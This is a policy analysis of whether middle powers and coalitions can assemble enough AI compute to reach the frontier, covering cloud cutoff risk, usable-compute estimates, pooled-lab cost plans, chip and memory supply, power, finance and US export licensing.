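Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that any foreign model used through a commercial service can disappear in the same way, without notice and usually without compensation. Customers using the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access. The government initially made no exception for allies, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government's concerns also affected OpenAI, which was asked to limit GPT-5.6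 to vetted partners.

However, the order applied to finished models, not rented chips. A foreign developer who was renting GPUs from Amazon on June 12 could keep training on them. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence about the risk of training a model on someone else's hardware, though it is direct evidence about the risk of relying on someone else's model.

The June order is still relevant, if indirect, evidence that the US government might restrict access to rented chips. Foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export before, so the order showed that the government was willing to extend export rules. Mayer Brown thought it created uncertainty for cloud companies as well. The government was already considering limits on cloud services for Chinese AI developers in 2023. Such limits would reduce American companies' revenue, but Anthropic's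 commercial interests did not prevent the June order.

The harm from a cutoff would depend on how long it lasted. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so a project that lost its chips for three weeks could resume from the last copy if that copy was stored somewhere it could still reach. A permanent cutoff would be much worse, because even with its partly trained model, the project would have to find several hundred thousand chips elsewhere, probably from another American company subject to the same order.

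If a project has a firm contract for rented chips, it is better to count them in full and separately reduce the state's odds of reaching the frontier to account for a possible cutoff. Counting each rented chip as, say, 80% of an owned one would be a mistake, because it treats the risk of a cutoff as a shortage of chips. A project with a 20% chance of losing its whole fleet has all the compute it needs in most cases and almost none in the others.

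A state's chance of keeping access to American clouds depends largely on its relations with Washington. A close ally might reasonably expect to keep its access, while a state at odds with the United States should probably not count on it for a project lasting several years. If the United States asks a state to give up frontier AI, the state has less to offer in return for concessions when its only realistic route is to rent American hardware, because the United States could close that route anyway.

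## How much compute a single project can assemble

At the end of 2025, China had the second-largest national stock of compute, roughly 2 million H100e, or about 10% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million, almost as much as all of China's companies, universities and government agencies combined. Europe had perhaps 1 million, divided among many owners.

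These are rough calculations. The Chinese total includes Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the European total. It gives the EU 5% of world compute, based on an incomplete count of data centres. That may well be too high, given the Carnegie Endowment's comparison of Europe's major sites with the one in Indiana, which had only about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Both totals cover chips sold, while OpenAI's covers chips in use, so China and Europe look slightly better off than they were.

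### From installed to usable compute

A developer can use only part of the compute in its country, plus whatever it rents. One way to estimate the amount is:

usable compute = installed compute × share under domestic control × share that can be taken from other uses × share that can work as one system + rented compute

Each share applies to the chips that remain after the previous step. Chips that a project rents from an American cloud company's data centre in the project's own country belong only in the last term, because otherwise they would count twice.

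The share under domestic control is the share of chips whose owners the government could realistically direct. It is probably close to 100% in China, where Chinese companies run most of the AI hardware, but it is much lower in most other countries, where American companies run about half of data-centre projects by value. Local ownership doesn't guarantee local control. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that European data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment sooner.

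Most of the remaining chips are already used to answer customers' queries, choose advertisements or run scientific models, so a new project can get only what it diverts from these uses. If all of OpenAI's chips were in the United States, they made up about 12% of the compute delivered to the country by the end of 2025. Only about half of this went to R&D, or 6% of the national total. OpenAI probably had the largest fleet of any developer, so even very rich companies in an open market take a small part of their country's compute.

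A government could take more compute by force. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a national project combining American AI compute would have four to five times as much as the largest existing project. They assumed ample political support. In practice, taking the chips would cut off businesses that depend on them and give cloud companies less reason to build in the country again.

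The share that can work as one system is the fraction of chips that one team can program and schedule together. A developer can run many of its experiments in separate clusters, but it needs at least one cluster large enough for its biggest run. For a model like Grok-3, that means about 135,000 H100s. A state with 500 separate clusters of 1,000 H100s each would have enough chips in total, but no cluster large enough to train such a model.

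Chinese developers also have to deal with many kinds of chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's compute by adding up each source:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The domestic total covers ten chip designers. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of it, and Alibaba's chip company, the second-largest contributor, for about 70,000. Engineers who have tuned a training program for Nvidia's chips have to adapt it for Huawei's, and again for Alibaba's. Almost half of the legally imported compute consists of H20s, which suit inference better than training. ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia wouldn't repair a cluster of smuggled chips, though other engineers might be able to. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about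 to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China's domestic chips are divided among many developers and often defective, which makes large training runs much harder but still possible.

Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate and the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. Including it raises the total available to Chinese companies from about 1.8 million to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This seems wrong for a run that stays inside one foreign data centre, since the chips there need fast links to each other but not to the developer's office. The delay would matter if a developer split one run between Malaysia and China.

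### What the formula gives for China and Europe

Nobody has measured the three shares for any country. The table below uses illustrative values to show how much they can reduce a national total. It compares the result with 800,000 H100e, the middle of the range that the leading developers used for R&D at the end of 2025.

| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute (H100e) | 2 million | 1 million |
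| Share under domestic control | 95% | 50% |
| Share that can work as one system | 50% | 50% |
| Usable compute if a project gets 20% of the available chips | 190,000 | 50,000 |
| Compute gap | 4 | 16 |
| Usable compute if the government diverts 50% | 475,000 | 125,000 |
| Compute gap | 1.7 | 6 |

The 20% case is generous to the Chinese project, since it assumes the project gets 9.5% of the country's compute for R&D, while OpenAI gets 6% of US compute. But the table leaves out rented chips. If one Chinese developer had a quarter of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad, it would have about 250,000 more H100e, and its gap in the 20% case would fall from 4 to 1.8.

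Errors in the three shares multiply, so if each share is too high by a factor of 1.5, the estimate of usable domestic compute is too high by a factor of 3.4. The shares also depend on one another. American cloud companies probably own many of Europe's largest and newest clusters, so the European chips left after excluding theirs may be more scattered than average. Europe also isn't a single state, so no government could direct all the European-owned chips, and a project in France or Germany alone would start from a much smaller total.

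### Why public supercomputers add so little

Governments often respond to a shortage of compute by building public machines. The EU has a network of 19 AI data centres from Finland to Spain, according to *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026). One of Europe's largest public machines, Germany's Jupiter, has 24,000 Nvidia GPUs, each roughly comparable to an H100. The whole machine therefore has about 3% of the compute a leading developer used for R&D at the end of 2025.

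Jupiter could train a substantial model if it did nothing else, but it is a public supercomputer, and many research groups apply for a share of its time. If one team got a tenth of Jupiter for a year, and each chip sustained a fifth of its peak speed, the team could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly more than training GPT-4 took in 2023, and about a fifteenth of what Grok-3 took in early 2025. A training run of that size would use the team's entire allocation, leaving nothing for experiments.

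Sharing public compute among many groups makes sense for science, where a hundred modest projects may well produce more than a single huge one. It does little for a state's chances of reaching the AI frontier, because those depend on its largest project. If a government doubles both the number of public chips and the number of groups using them, its installed compute doubles, but each group has only as much as before.

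The EU's planned "gigafactories" are much bigger. The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026 and expects each to have at least 100,000 advanced chips. If these are as powerful as Nvidia's GB200, each site would have about 250,000 H100e and all seven together would have about 1.75 million, the same as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

A European developer would get only part of this. Under the terms that Open Future describes, private consortia will build and run the sites, and public bodies will commit in advance to buying computing time. The EU can buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its purchases. If each side pays 17% and this buys about a third of the time, the public share of one gigafactory would be around 85,000 H100e, divided among researchers, start-ups and government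 agencies. The operators can sell the rest to anyone, including American cloud companies.

The money is also less certain than the announcement implies. Of the €10 billion in public funding, the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, and another €4 billion depends on a budget that its members have yet to agree on. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still be American.

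A national programme can avoid dividing its compute among developers by backing only one. Japan has come closer to this than South Korea, where several domestic consortia compete for support. Japan's Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and industrial machines. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. Even if each GPU were worth ten H100s, the cluster would equal 275,000 H100s, a third of what a leading developer used for R&D at the end of 2025.

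### Leicht's $500 billion project

Since no middle power has enough compute alone, several writers have proposed that states combine what they have. The most detailed costing comes from Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, written days after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In this plan, a coalition of democracies would spend about $500 billion over four years to build a new frontier lab:

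| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 3,000 technical employees | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies outside the US and China | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers for the first phase | $25 billion |
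| Energy, power plants and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht based the compute figure on the planned buildout of one major American lab. The project would need less compute for inference than a company with millions of customers, but perhaps more for R&D. The chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht warns that these numbers could be well off and is confident only of their order of magnitude.

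Leicht's cost estimate looks plausible. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $200 billion to $240 billion. Leicht's higher figure includes a premium for inexperience and for buying in a crowded market.

This may be too little compute, however. Three million Blackwell chips provide about 7.5 million H100e, close to what OpenAI was on course to have by the end of 2026. Even if the project used all of this for R&D, the leaders' R&D fleets would match it around the middle of 2027 if they kept quadrupling every year. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after the launch, which would be mid-2028 at the earliest. The plan could still work if the leaders' growth slows, or if the coalition buys its chips late enough to get better ones for the same money.

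The project would have to start with existing compute while its data centres were being built. Leicht would take public supercomputers away from their current users and rent chips wherever possible, and expects researchers to move smoothly from there to more R&D compute than a major lab has. The $25 billion for this phase seems low. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a cluster of about 300,000 H100e and part of another, so $25 billion would cover a similar deal for 20 months. Compute on that scale would leave the project well short of a leading lab until its own sites opened.

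A small group of founders would run the lab like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the lab. Members would pay most of their contribution at the start and could not withdraw it, so that leaving would be expensive.

Leicht doubts in the essay that any of this will happen, and said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that probably no treasury in the world would be happy to buy its share. Leicht's preferred strategy for now is to trade with the United States for access to its models. The project would become the right choice only if that failed and governments were willing to pay for it.

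### A cheaper version of the same idea

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. In a November 2025 blueprint, they argue that "AI bridge powers", roughly middle powers with substantial AI skills, could together build competitive frontier models within a few years. They propose a few core research facilities, with computing spread over more sites, and a mix of public oversight and independent management.

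Their economic argument is that countries can share the cost of training a model and each pay for their own inference. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that train one together avoid paying for it ten times, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, presents the same plan and compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The post does not represent the OECD's official view.

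The blueprint relies heavily on machines that Europe already has or plans to build, such as Jupiter and the gigafactories. It puts the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion, less than a tenth of Leicht's compute budget. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up with the frontier would take much more investment, but they think a coalition could do it without matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which approached the performance of the leading models at lower cost.

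That is better evidence for following the frontier than for reaching it. The blueprint describes DeepSeek's and Mistral's models as performing below frontier models. Its cost projections also cover only part of what a leading developer buys. It expects the largest training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest cluster $20.6 billion, which a coalition could afford. But a leading developer's R&D fleet is several times the size of the cluster used for one large run.

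A coalition willing to stay a year behind would need far less compute. Both plans reject this aim, partly because followers learn a lot by using the leaders' models and copying what they can, which becomes harder if governments restrict access to those models. Leicht also argues that the expense is justified only if the United States keeps its best models to itself, since buying American models is otherwise cheaper. In that situation, Leicht argues, even a short lead matters, so a follower is of little use. That seems too strong, because a model a year behind could still keep hospitals and government offices running during a cutoff, even if it gave no military edge.

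### What pooling changes

Installed compute is the easiest term for a coalition to increase, because its members can add their chips together. All the countries outside the United States and China had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. If local owners controlled half of this, governments diverted half of that, and half of the diverted compute could work as one system, a single project would have 450,000 H100e. Even with emergency powers, a coalition of all these countries would have had only about half the compute that a leading developer used for R&D.

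Pooling helps mainly with buying new chips. Ten governments can place an order that none could justify alone and avoid building ten clusters that are all too small. They might also rent more compute on better terms. The share under domestic control stays the same, since an American company's data centre in Spain belongs to that company whether or not Spain joins a coalition.

Splitting the chips between countries makes it harder to use them as one system. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their changes to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, while a large cluster might finish each step's calculations in about ten seconds. A project can buy faster connections. It can also combine the changes less often, but the sites then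 work for longer with different versions of the weights, which can make training less effective.

Supporters of pooling point to a collaboration between GENCI, France's national computing agency, and the University of Bristol on methods that let separate centres train a shared model without moving their data. These methods could help hospitals or companies that don't want to share their records. But the collaboration is weak evidence that a coalition could train a frontier model across borders, which would take far more communication than most shared research projects.

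The simplest solution is to put most of the new chips in one or two places and use the smaller sites for experiments and inference, but that creates a political problem. Brookings reports that EU members compete over where compute will go, who will pay and whose company will lead. A project that pleased all of them would probably have too many sites. Leicht also expects some treasuries to insist on local investment.

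Pooling doesn't remove the dependence on American chips. Leicht's 3 million Blackwell-class chips would equal the number of Blackwells Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The US government could block such an order quite easily, and a project that openly aimed to match American labs would give it a reason to. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold products that American companies need, such as ASML's lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in lobbying for the sale. The threat is more credible from a coalition than from the Netherlands alone, but carrying it out would also hurt the members' own companies.

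The American government might prefer to divide the coalition, and could offer one member data centres and guaranteed access to models in return for leaving. Leicht considers Britain a likely target. Because of this risk, Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first. Some pressure may already exist. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. Under the draft, members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The draft seems to be aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a middle-power AI project. Reuters could not establish whether the government would send it.

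Negotiations also take time. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would be scarcer and the leading labs further ahead. Even this may be too low, because the threshold quadruples every year. A six-month delay therefore doubles the compute the project needs, and chip prices don't fall nearly fast enough to make up for it.

Middle powers could test the coalition before paying for the lab. In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj suggests that they first combine their control over chipmaking equipment, memory and energy to bargain for access to American models. The United States could break up this coalition too, by making separate deals with its members, but they would find out before spending $500 billion. However, a failed attempt would take time, and the lab would cost even more to build afterwards.

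## Whether the gap is closing

A state closes its gap only if its usable compute grows faster than the frontier threshold. The threshold is rising about fourfold a year, so even a state that triples its compute every year is falling behind.

### How long catching up takes

If the state and the frontier both grow at steady rates, the time needed is:

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ (ln of the state's yearly growth factor − ln of the frontier's)

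Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a state has a gap of 20 and its compute grows sixfold a year while the frontier's grows fourfold. The gap shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each year and reaches 1 after about seven years. If the state's compute grew only threefold a year, it would never catch up, and the gap would widen to about 27 after one year and 47 after three.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the frontier moves. This table gives the years needed to close a gap of 20:

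| Frontier's yearly growth | State doubles | State triples | State grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Never | Never | 7.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Never | 16 | 3.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 10 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The longer catch-up times are unrealistic because no state can sustain such growth for that long. A state with a gap of 20 at the end of 2025 had about 40,000 H100e. If it grew sixfold a year until it caught up, it would need more than 20 billion H100e, over 1,000 times what the chip industry had sold by the end of 2025. In practice, a state has to catch up within a few years or wait for the frontier to slow down. If the frontier grows fourfold a year, closing a gap of 20 in three years takes elevenfold growth every year.

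If the state is willing to trail the frontier by a year instead of matching it, its compute gap falls from 20-fold to 5-fold, and growing its compute sixfold a year would close that gap in four years.

Very fast growth is common when a country starts with almost nothing, but it is a poor guide to later growth. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne site in Johor, Malaysia, grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, an eightfold increase in 13 months. It expected the site to reach 490,000 by October, or about 2.2-fold growth per year.

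### The growth of world compute

The growth of world compute can be measured by total stock or by new sales, and the two give different rates. The stock, which is all the AI compute that chip companies have delivered so far, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that the amount of compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

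If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so about 13 million were new. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, a 2.7-fold increase. With the same sales growth in 2027, the stock would grow 2.6-fold.

Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be due to timing, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July.

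The stock turns over so quickly that a country's position can change within a year. In the example above, a country that began 2026 with 1% of the world's compute and bought 3% of the new chips would end the year with more than 2%. A country's share rises only while its share of new chips is larger than its share of the existing stock.

### If the leaders slow down

Epoch AI expects the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to slow toward that of the whole industry once the two companies use most of the world's supply. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together allow compute to grow about 2.2-fold a year. For fourfold growth to continue, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year.

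OpenAI's plans imply a mild slowdown in its growth. The company forecasts a power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If this means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold a year in the two years before. Computing power would grow somewhat faster because newer chips are more efficient.

How much a slower frontier would help a government catch up depends on the cause of the slowdown. If the leaders cannot get enough chips, a government will probably have the same trouble, and will be competing with customers who have bought from the same suppliers for years. A slowdown caused by nervous investors would be a better opportunity, because chips would become cheaper and easier to get, and a government willing to spend during the slump could narrow the gap.

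### A forecast of regional shares

Europe 2031 forecasts how compute will be distributed among regions up to 2031, measured in gigawatts:

| Region | Now | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 5% | Slightly above 5%, after a peak of 8% in 2028 |
| China | About 11% | About 15% |
| Other countries outside the United States | Not stated | About 11% |
| United States | Not stated | A little under 70% |

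The forecast is for world capacity to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Yearly growth slows from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe 2031 forecasts about 700 of these machines by then. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce 390 to 430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, so the capacity forecast is close to but within that limit.

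The European figures come from a list of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW, which total about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. Europe 2031 assumes that companies and governments will complete most of their announced projects, which seems optimistic. It also assumes that European policy gets no more ambitious. The near-term figures are also somewhat inconsistent. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it will reach about 66 GW, and Europe's 2 GW would be 3% of that instead of 5%. The list may be missing some sites.

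Even if the forecast is right, a steady share of 5% would not close Europe's gap, because Europe's compute would grow only as fast as the world's while that of the leading developers grows faster. Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that raises Europe's share to 15% by 2031, mostly by reducing the United States' share. Chip factories are already running close to full capacity, so Europe would be getting chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

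China's rise to 15% of the world's gigawatts may not improve its ability to train models much. If Chinese chips kept delivering about 40% as much compute per gigawatt as chips elsewhere, that share would provide about 7% of the world's H100e.

### Announced and delivered capacity

Much of the forecast for other countries depends on gigawatt-scale projects that are at an early stage. Europe 2031 lists announcements of 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. With Canada and Brazil, the total is almost 24 GW, nearly as much as the world had at the start of 2026.

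The UAE has the largest single plan, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi led by the Emirati company G42. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. Its first 200 MW were still due in 2026 when EconoTimes published *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) in late October. Epoch AI recorded no working compute at the site by November 2025, and expected about 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028.

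Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that officials now expect to spread the project's later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection.

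Stargate UAE will be far from the threshold even if it opens on time. If a leading developer's research fleet grows fourfold a year, it would be about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 12.8 million a year later. Even if the UAE could take every chip back from OpenAI, the site would have a gap of 13 in December 2026 and about 6 in January 2028.

Saudi Arabia is further behind its announcements. Humain, the state-backed AI company, plans more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). The projects that have started are far smaller:

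- A system with AMD chips is serving customers. The partners plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and to reach 1 GW by 2030 (Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia*, 2026).
- Builders have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, as MEED reported in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- A 100 MW site in Riyadh was still at the tender stage in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).
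- An expanded deal with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs, with the first due in late 2026 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026).

If the 27,000 GPUs are about as powerful as the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026, they will provide about 105,000 H100e. But 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves about 43,000 H100e for everyone else.

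*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that South Korea has announced 4 GW but had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in June 2026. India's 5 GW may also take a long time to build. The American company Colt opened a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while the first 147 MW of OpenAI's site in Texas took 13 months. The Mumbai site is one case and may not be typical.

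In the Europe 2031 forecast, France has almost 8 GW of capacity in 2031, or 37% of Europe's total. France still has to build almost all of that capacity, since most European AI compute is now in the Nordic countries and the whole continent will have only about 2 GW at the end of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

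### Chip supply

The tightest constraint in 2026 is the supply of chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) explains that power for data centres was the most common bottleneck in 2024 and 2025. Demand for chips has since grown beyond what factories can produce.

AI chipmakers used to expand by outbidding smartphone companies for production time at TSMC and by buying a larger share of the world's memory. They have now mostly run out of room to do either. TSMC's most important production lines for AI chips have been running at or above full capacity since late 2025, and it reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory company SK Hynix said the memory shortage could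 last until 2030.

A government entering this market is in a weak position because much of the output is already under long-term contracts and TSMC favours customers with a long record of reliable orders. To match a leading developer's research fleet at the end of 2026, a state would need about 3.2 million H100e, or 14% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship that year. It probably couldn't buy that much on short notice, even if it had the money.

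### Huawei's output

China is trying to avoid this constraint, and American export controls, by making its own chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI compares the output of the two companies:

| Year | Huawei (H100e) | Nvidia (H100e) | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |

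The main limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects Huawei to make that year, only about 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million would use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for some work.

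Chinese memory production is growing quickly, so this limit should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028, if Huawei's chips used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

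Smuggling would narrow the gap but not close it. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's, and the memory would cost over $40 billion. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2028.

These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about factories and product plans. They also cover only Huawei, which will be competing with other Chinese designers for the same memory. *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) provides a rough check on the near-term growth, reporting that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60% in 2026, to $12 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output rise by about 66%. Both rates are well below the growth of the frontier.

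Comparisons with Nvidia can still make China's prospects look worse than they are, since a developer doesn't need to match Nvidia's output. If one Chinese developer got all 880,000 H100e that Huawei makes in 2026, it would have a gap of less than 4 at the end of the year, before counting any chips it already had. The chips would be harder to use, though. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

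### Power

Chips need electricity, and countries differ in how fast they can connect a large site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from approving a project to running chips at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE figure leaves out any delay from the war. Most of the other countries they studied take two to three years.

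A one-year delay to a 100 MW American data centre costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. For a state trying to reach the frontier, the rise in the threshold during the delay matters more. The threshold would rise tenfold in the 20 months between a typical Emirati opening date and a German one. Developers usually install the chips last, so the German project would have newer ones, but chip efficiency improves much more slowly than the threshold rises.

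Large campuses can also strain a small country's power system. At full size, the UAE campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Some governments are building the power supply first. In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that $373 million of this is for grid connections that could support 1 GW, and the rest is for chips needing only about 25 MW. With Nvidia's GB200, 25 MW would support about 30,000 H100e, or 1% of the threshold at the end of 2026. The extra grid capacity could save time later, if Humain can get the chips to use it.

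### Finance

Cheap electricity does little to make up for a shortage of money. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), models the cost of producing compute in 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 MW of installed capacity.

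Borrowing costs matter more than electricity prices. If a local company in a developing country pays 10 percentage points more for its capital than a large Western cloud company, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. For a fleet of 800,000 GPUs running continuously, the difference would add about $2 billion a year. Lokshin concludes that a country's credibility with foreign customers and investors is a bigger obstacle than its power prices.

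The model is about exporting compute, and a state that wants its own frontier AI system may not care whether foreigners trust it with their data. But the small cost differences are relevant to that state too. A 20% saving would buy 25% more compute on the same budget, which would reduce a fourfold gap to 3.2-fold.

The total cost is the harder problem. At about $50,000 for each Blackwell chip in a server, 3.2 million H100e would cost about $64 billion. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would buy about 125,000 H100e at the same price. The leaders' finances are tightening too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. But these companies can still borrow on better terms than most developing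 countries can.

### Permission to import

A state with money, electricity and a willing supplier may still need the US government's approval to import American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including France and South Korea, could import the chips without a national limit. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Governments that signed security agreements had higher limits, and approved cloud companies had separate allowances.

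The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, just before companies had to comply. A fixed cap would have become much more restrictive as the frontier advanced. A project with 50,000 H100s would have had a gap of 16 at the end of 2025 and about 250 at the end of 2027 if the threshold kept quadrupling each year.

Without the framework, the United States relies on licences. Exporters generally need one to send advanced chips to China, the Gulf states and several other destinations. They also generally need one to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips will be used elsewhere. Other exports to France, South Korea and India are generally exempt. Licensing lets the US government attach conditions to each deal. The UAE cut its AI ties with China and agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. A Gulf state could therefore expand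 its computing capacity faster than under the old cap, but only while Washington approves.

Chip shortages could make American officials less willing to allow exports. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China, including older models that use the same scarce factory capacity, leaves one fewer for American companies and their allies. It still favours exports to allies, partly because American companies need more data centre space abroad. Those exports would raise installed compute in allied countries without necessarily giving local developers more compute.

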